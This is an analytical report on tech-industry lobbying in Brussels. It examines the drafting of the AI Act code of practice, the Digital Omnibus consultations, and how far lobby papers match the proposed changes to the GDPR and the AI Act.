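The Dutch publication Emerce looked only at Commission meetings, from January 2025 to September 2026. It found an average of 5.5 meetings per American company and 2.4 per European one, according to *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). Excluding American groups with a European registered address, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, lowers the ratio from more than two to 1.6. The American companies counted include a bank, JPMorgan Chase, so these figures too cover more than Big Tech.

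### The AI Act and its code of practice

*Byte by byte* (2023), the main study of access during the AI Act negotiations, is by Corporate Europe Observatory alone. It draws on internal documents and lobby data and concludes that tech companies had disproportionate and often top-level access in 2023, and that this helped them keep out requirements for foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Negotiators then left much of the detail on these models to a voluntary code of practice, which thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting in September 2024.

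Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, examines the drafting of the AI Code of Practice. Its introduction credits the study to both Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, as does Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The researchers interviewed people involved, some of them anonymously, and analysed lobby papers rather than counting meetings.

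More than 1,000 stakeholders told the Commission's AI Office they were interested in taking part, and nearly 400 organisations received approval. Companies that develop large AI models were invited to separate workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up almost half of the reported invitation list.

The other 350 or so organisations could attend only the plenaries and working-group meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. They could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

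Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. Those stakeholders did include more organisations, but the developers had a way to speak to the drafters that the others lacked.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels. His reply is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to model providers. A better defence is that the code was written for these companies, which could also refuse to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Two outside commentators, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), agreed with the groups, writing in *How US Firms Are Weakening the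 EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access.

The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. In June 2025 they announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about two of them, Wavestone and Intellera (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders told the groups that the consultants prepared meetings and sometimes summarised the written comments that went to the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be politically problematic.

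### The Omnibus workshops

Before proposing the Digital Omnibus, the Commission held five "reality checks", workshops on how existing rules work in practice. In their 2026 league report, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory count 138 attendees, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. That is the most one-sided of the settings for which they give comparable figures:

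| Setting | Business | NGOs and similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on the new competition tool, 2020 | 65% | about 12% |
| Commission meetings on the DSA and DMA, 2019–2021 | 75% | 19% |
| Commissioners' cabinets, all subjects, 2025 | 69% | 16% |
| Digital Omnibus workshops | 83% | 7% |

The cabinet figures come from the news service Table.Media, which also found that NGOs' share of these meetings had fallen from 22% under the first von der Leyen Commission. The DSA and DMA meetings were therefore fairly typical of that period.

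It makes sense to invite companies to a workshop about compliance, because they have to follow the rules. But the Omnibus would also change people's rights over their personal data, and few of those present were there to speak for the people affected. Under the Commission's 2021 guidelines, officials should consult broadly and seek a full range of views, so that particular interests do not skew the conclusions. The Commission is now revising its consultation standards, and Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) found in *By invitation only* that the revision sets no requirements on balance, transparency or registration for reality checks. Their study is mainly about an earlier omnibus on companies' sustainability duties, but the standards would also apply to digital laws.

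### Access and influence

All these counts measure opportunities to influence officials. A company that meets officials every few days has more chances to explain its position, answer objections and learn early what a draft will contain. For the code of practice, it could also do this in meetings closed to its critics. The counts don't show what anyone said or whether it changed an official's mind, so a meeting in which a commissioner turns down every request counts as much as one that produces a new clause.

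Access also does not guarantee results. Three quarters of the Commission's meetings on the DSA and DMA were with business, and according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, the large platforms went well beyond standard lobbying to derail or weaken the two laws. The EU still enacted both in 2022, though perhaps in a milder form than it otherwise would have.

In the Financial Times count, WWF and Transport & Environment met officials and MEPs more often than Google did, yet environmental organisations struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy. Transport & Environment's total of 410 meetings also does not show how its access had changed. The group told the newspaper that it had become harder to meet MEPs from the European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament and a leading force behind the cuts to business regulation.

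## Comparing lobby papers with legal texts

Meeting records rarely show what a lobbyist asked for. To find out, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory collect the papers that companies send to officials and compare the demands in them with the text of a proposed law. When the two match, the groups usually treat this as a sign that the lobbying worked. A match alone can't prove that, because others may have wanted the same change, including the officials who drafted it.

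### Where the papers come from

The researchers use four kinds of documents:

- Replies to Commission consultations, which anyone can read online.
- Position papers in the German lobby register, where lobbyists have to publish the main papers they send to the federal government or parliament. The EU register has no such rule.
- Letters and emails that authorities release after an access-to-documents request, sometimes with gaps.
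- Leaks, mainly of government papers and draft laws. The privacy organisation noyb published the German government's proposals for the GDPR in 2025 and an Irish draft of the Council's position in September 2026.

For their January 2026 analysis of the Digital Omnibus, the two groups relied mostly on consultation replies. They quote seven companies and associations from the Commission's call for evidence, which closed in mid-October 2025, about five weeks before the proposal. These replies are easy to check and certainly reached the Commission. But companies write them for publication, so they may leave out what lobbyists say in private.

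### Who pays for the papers

Some lobby papers come from organisations that look independent of the large companies. In *The Lobby Network*, Bank and colleagues therefore traced company funding of think tanks and start-up associations. One think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, named funders after LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory publicly questioned it.

Such funding is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that the funders decide what a think tank writes, since companies may support researchers who already agree with them. Even so, officials may mistake several papers with the same backers for independent opinions.

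Allied for Startups, another organisation in the 2021 study, describes itself as the policy voice of start-ups, but LobbyControl calls it a "Big Tech front group". LobbyControl (2025) announced in October that the register had made the association correct its entry, after LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that it had under-reported its lobby budget for years. This is one of the few confirmed cases of under-reporting in the technology sector. The correction does not show whether start-ups or platforms set the association's positions.

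### The eight changes in the January 2026 analysis

On 14 January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their comparison of the Omnibus with lobby papers. It covers five changes to data protection and privacy law and three to the AI Act. The table includes CCIA, Dot Europe and ITI, associations that represent Big Tech companies, among others.

| Commission proposal | Lobby demand |
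|---|---|
| GDPR Article 4: data is not personal for a company that cannot identify the person | DigitalEurope and Microsoft Germany wanted a similar limit |
| GDPR Article 12(5): companies may refuse "abusive" requests for access to data | Google wanted an exemption for "disproportionate effort" |
| GDPR Articles 9 and 88c: companies may train AI on personal data without consent | CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted this; Dot Europe wanted more room for sensitive data |
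| GDPR Article 22: more automated decisions | Insurance Europe wanted to end the general ban |
| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3): cookie rules for personal data move to the GDPR, with more exceptions | Google and Microsoft wanted the move, or else more exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 49(2): no registration for systems that companies themselves judge not to be high-risk | Dot Europe wanted the same; DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether |
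| AI Act: later start for the rules on high-risk systems | CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted a delay; Meta wanted to pause the act |
| AI Act, Article 4a: wider use of sensitive data to detect bias | Google and ITI wanted this for all AI systems |

The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight as closely aligned with tech companies' positions. This count is generous, because some of the matches are much weaker than others.

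The registration change is probably the best match. Dot Europe named the article and described the exact case in which companies should not have to register. Few people outside the industry would think to ask for this, although the Commission's aim of reducing paperwork could also have led to the change.

On bias, the lobby demand closely matches the groups' description of the legal change. But the sentence the groups quote from Article 4a covers only high-risk systems, so their printed comparison doesn't show the extension to other systems.

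Meta had asked for a pause in the implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act. The Commission proposed a narrower delay. According to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*, it would postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months so that the technical standards companies need would be ready.

For AI training, the Commission relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent unless people's own interests outweigh the company's. Almost every tech association lobbied for this. CCIA asked the Commission to "reaffirm" the ground and go beyond a non-binding opinion from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national data protection authorities. The industry was therefore partly seeking certainty about an argument it could already make.

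### The definition of personal data

The GDPR protects only personal data, so the definition of that term in Article 4 determines what the law covers. The dispute is about pseudonymised data, in which a code or number replaces a person's name. Under the Commission's text, information would "not be personal for a given entity where that entity cannot identify" the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This would hold even if a later recipient, such as a data broker, could identify the person.

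DigitalEurope had asked the EU to make clear that such data falls outside the definition "when recipients cannot reasonably re-identify individuals". In both texts, the same data can be personal for one company but not for another. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warn that companies could then track users outside the GDPR by declaring themselves unable to identify anyone.

The idea also had a basis in EU law. The GDPR's preamble already refers to the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. European technology associations cited that ruling in FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) when they asked lawmakers to write this "relative approach" into the GDPR.

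The timing also doesn't establish where the Commission got the argument. The register number of Microsoft Germany's paper suggests it dates from June 2024, more than a year before the ruling, but a lower EU court had taken a similar view in the same case in April 2023. Microsoft could have taken the argument from that court, and the Commission could have taken it from the court or from Microsoft.

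The ruling may not explain the whole proposal. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, pointed to the court's position and said that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". If that is right, the Commission went further than the judges required, and lobbying is a plausible reason.

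### The right of access

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. In 2023, Uber and Ola drivers who had been dismissed by automated systems won a court case over this right. Ola had argued that their requests were an abuse.

Article 12(5) already lets companies charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission wants to extend this to access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which it treats as abuse. A company would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive.

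Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compare this with a paper that Google sent to the German government on 16 August 2025. Google wanted companies to be able to charge for a reply or refuse to give one if it would take "a disproportionate effort", given the scope of the data processing and the cost. In its own paper, the German government later lobbied for limits on access, and the groups write that Big Tech was the real force behind those proposals.

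However, Google's exception depends on the company's costs, while the Commission's depends on the person's motive. If an employee asked for a few easily found records to use in a pay dispute, the company might be able to refuse under the Commission's text but not under Google's. Google also wanted an exemption covering Articles 15 to 22, which include the rights to correct and delete data, while the Commission's new ground applies only to access requests.

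Most of the wording the two versions share was already in the law. Google's paper is good evidence that the company wanted weaker rights, but not that this clause came from Google. The clause more likely came from a German debate about employees who use access requests against their employers, for instance to prove unpaid overtime. The German government called such use abuse and pressed the EU for limits, which employers in any industry could have wanted.

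### Automated decisions

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The Commission would allow them whenever they are necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made them.

On Article 22, the two groups attribute more influence to insurers than to technology companies. Insurance Europe, the industry's association, had asked the EU to treat the article as a right that people can invoke rather than a ban. Insurers and banks had a clear motive, because the Court of Justice had restricted the use of automated credit scores in 2023. In the passage that the groups quote, CCIA complains only about overlapping definitions.

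They add that Big Tech would still benefit, since platforms could fully automate the moderation of posts. That benefit is an effect of the change and is little evidence of its origin. But because they acknowledge another industry's influence, the analysis is more trustworthy than its title, which attributes the whole roll-back to Big Tech.

### The Council's position and the Meta email

The next joint investigation, by Duffy and Vranken, follows the data part of the Omnibus into the Council. Early in 2026, the member states deleted the Commission's new definition of personal data in their first compromise, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*.

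In March 2026 Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official. He had heard that the Council, then under Cyprus's presidency, was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and asked whether there was time to discuss it. Duffy and Vranken, who first published the email, take it as a sign of great alarm. The email shows that Meta was following closed negotiations and knew whom to ask, but not whether the conversation took place or whether Denmark changed its position.

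Member states removed the AI training clause from the main text in June. In July, Ireland took over the presidency and the job of drafting compromises. A leaked Irish draft put the clause back, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). Vranken told the newspaper that the draft went even further than the Commission's proposal and that Ireland could not be an "honest broker". The presidency's spokesperson declined to comment on that charge but said the package would fully uphold data privacy.

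Barry Colfer, of the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin, said that Ireland's position was not unique and reflected divisions across the EU. Ireland also has its own reason to favour the industry, since two companies, understood to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of its corporate tax in 2024. Its government might therefore defend tech companies even without being lobbied.

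Germany apparently supported the AI clause but opposed the package, a more mixed position than Duffy and Vranken's summary suggests. They write that German support helped restore many of the contested proposals, and The Brussels Times also reported informal German backing for the AI clause. Yet Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's final position. The German government had wanted a prior impact assessment, among other things, and disliked parts of the cookie rules.

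The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026:

| | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Narrower definition | Existing definition, with new rules on pseudonymisation |
| AI training | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest, with a right to object |
| Cookies | Rules for personal data move to the GDPR; users can set their choice once, for example in the browser | Rules stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with more exceptions; no central setting |
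| Reporting of cyber incidents | One EU portal | National portals |

Duffy and Vranken call this a far-reaching deregulation of data protection. The AI clause supports that description best. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) argues that the clause would let companies use almost any personal data for AI, and that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway.

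However, the industry did not get the new definition of personal data. Rudl notes that the new pseudonymisation rules are also meant to make AI training easier, so the industry may still get part of what it wanted. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the final law will depend on negotiations after that.

### From likeness to influence

The January analysis cannot show how often lobbyists fail, because the groups started with changes the Commission had made and then looked for matching demands. A stronger test would be to list every demand in a set of lobby papers and count how many the Commission accepted.

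The associations' letter on FEDMA's website can be compared with what the Council decided, although three requests make a very small test. In June 2026 the associations asked lawmakers to keep a legal basis for AI training, adopt the relative definition of personal data and keep the single portal for reporting data breaches. The Council accepted the first request and refused the other two.

The cookie rules show another weakness of the method. Google preferred to move the rules to the GDPR, but it also suggested keeping them where they were and adding exceptions, for example to measure audiences. Microsoft gave the same two options. The Commission chose roughly the first and the Council the second, so a researcher could find a match with Google's paper in either text.

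The Commission's cookie proposal also included a central setting, opposed by Google, that would spare users repeated banners. The January analysis doesn't mention this setting. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that by June, after intensive lobbying, the Council wanted to delete it. This is better evidence of influence on the Council than on the Commission, but Germany and France also had their own argument, that the setting could harm European businesses.

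Political pressure for deregulation also came from outside Big Tech. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the complexity of EU law, including the GDPR. The *Open letter to the Council* (2026), published on the magazine publishers' website magazinemedia.eu, cites Draghi's report and a similar one by Enrico Letta in support of the Omnibus. In *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv wanted negotiators to return to the Commission's original ambition. On 19 March 2026, national leaders also called for the momentum to be kept up, according to a Council of the EU document.

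The technology expert Robin Berjon also traces the package to the Draghi and Letta reports and considers their basic idea sound. But Berjon (2026) finds in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that most of the data provisions examined would work against the Commission's aims.

These reports explain why the Commission reopened the laws better than they explain its choice of clauses. A general call for simpler rules does not lead directly to the deletion of Article 49(2) of the AI Act. Lobbying is a more convincing explanation for narrow changes like that one, but it is still an inference. Dated internal drafts, or emails in which officials discuss a company's wording, would be much stronger evidence than a similarity between two finished texts.

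### Replies from companies and the Commission

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which invites companies to answer allegations against them, asked eight organisations to respond to the January analysis: Google, Meta, Microsoft, CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe, ITI and Insurance Europe. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond.

Most of the replies the Centre published concern a different report, which Corporate Europe Observatory released alone in February 2026. That report covers lobbying against the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would target addictive features of social media. Apple, Snap, TikTok, Allied for Startups, DigitalEurope, FEDMA and three other associations rejected its claims. CCIA declined to comment, and Dot Europe did not respond. When an organisation commented on both reports, the Centre combined its comments into one response, so DigitalEurope's reply may also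 address the January analysis.

In October 2026, the Commission rejected Transparency International's accusation that two EU politicians had given American companies and organisations privileged access during a deregulation reform, as Verstl (2026) reports in *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*. This denial was not a response to LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory either.
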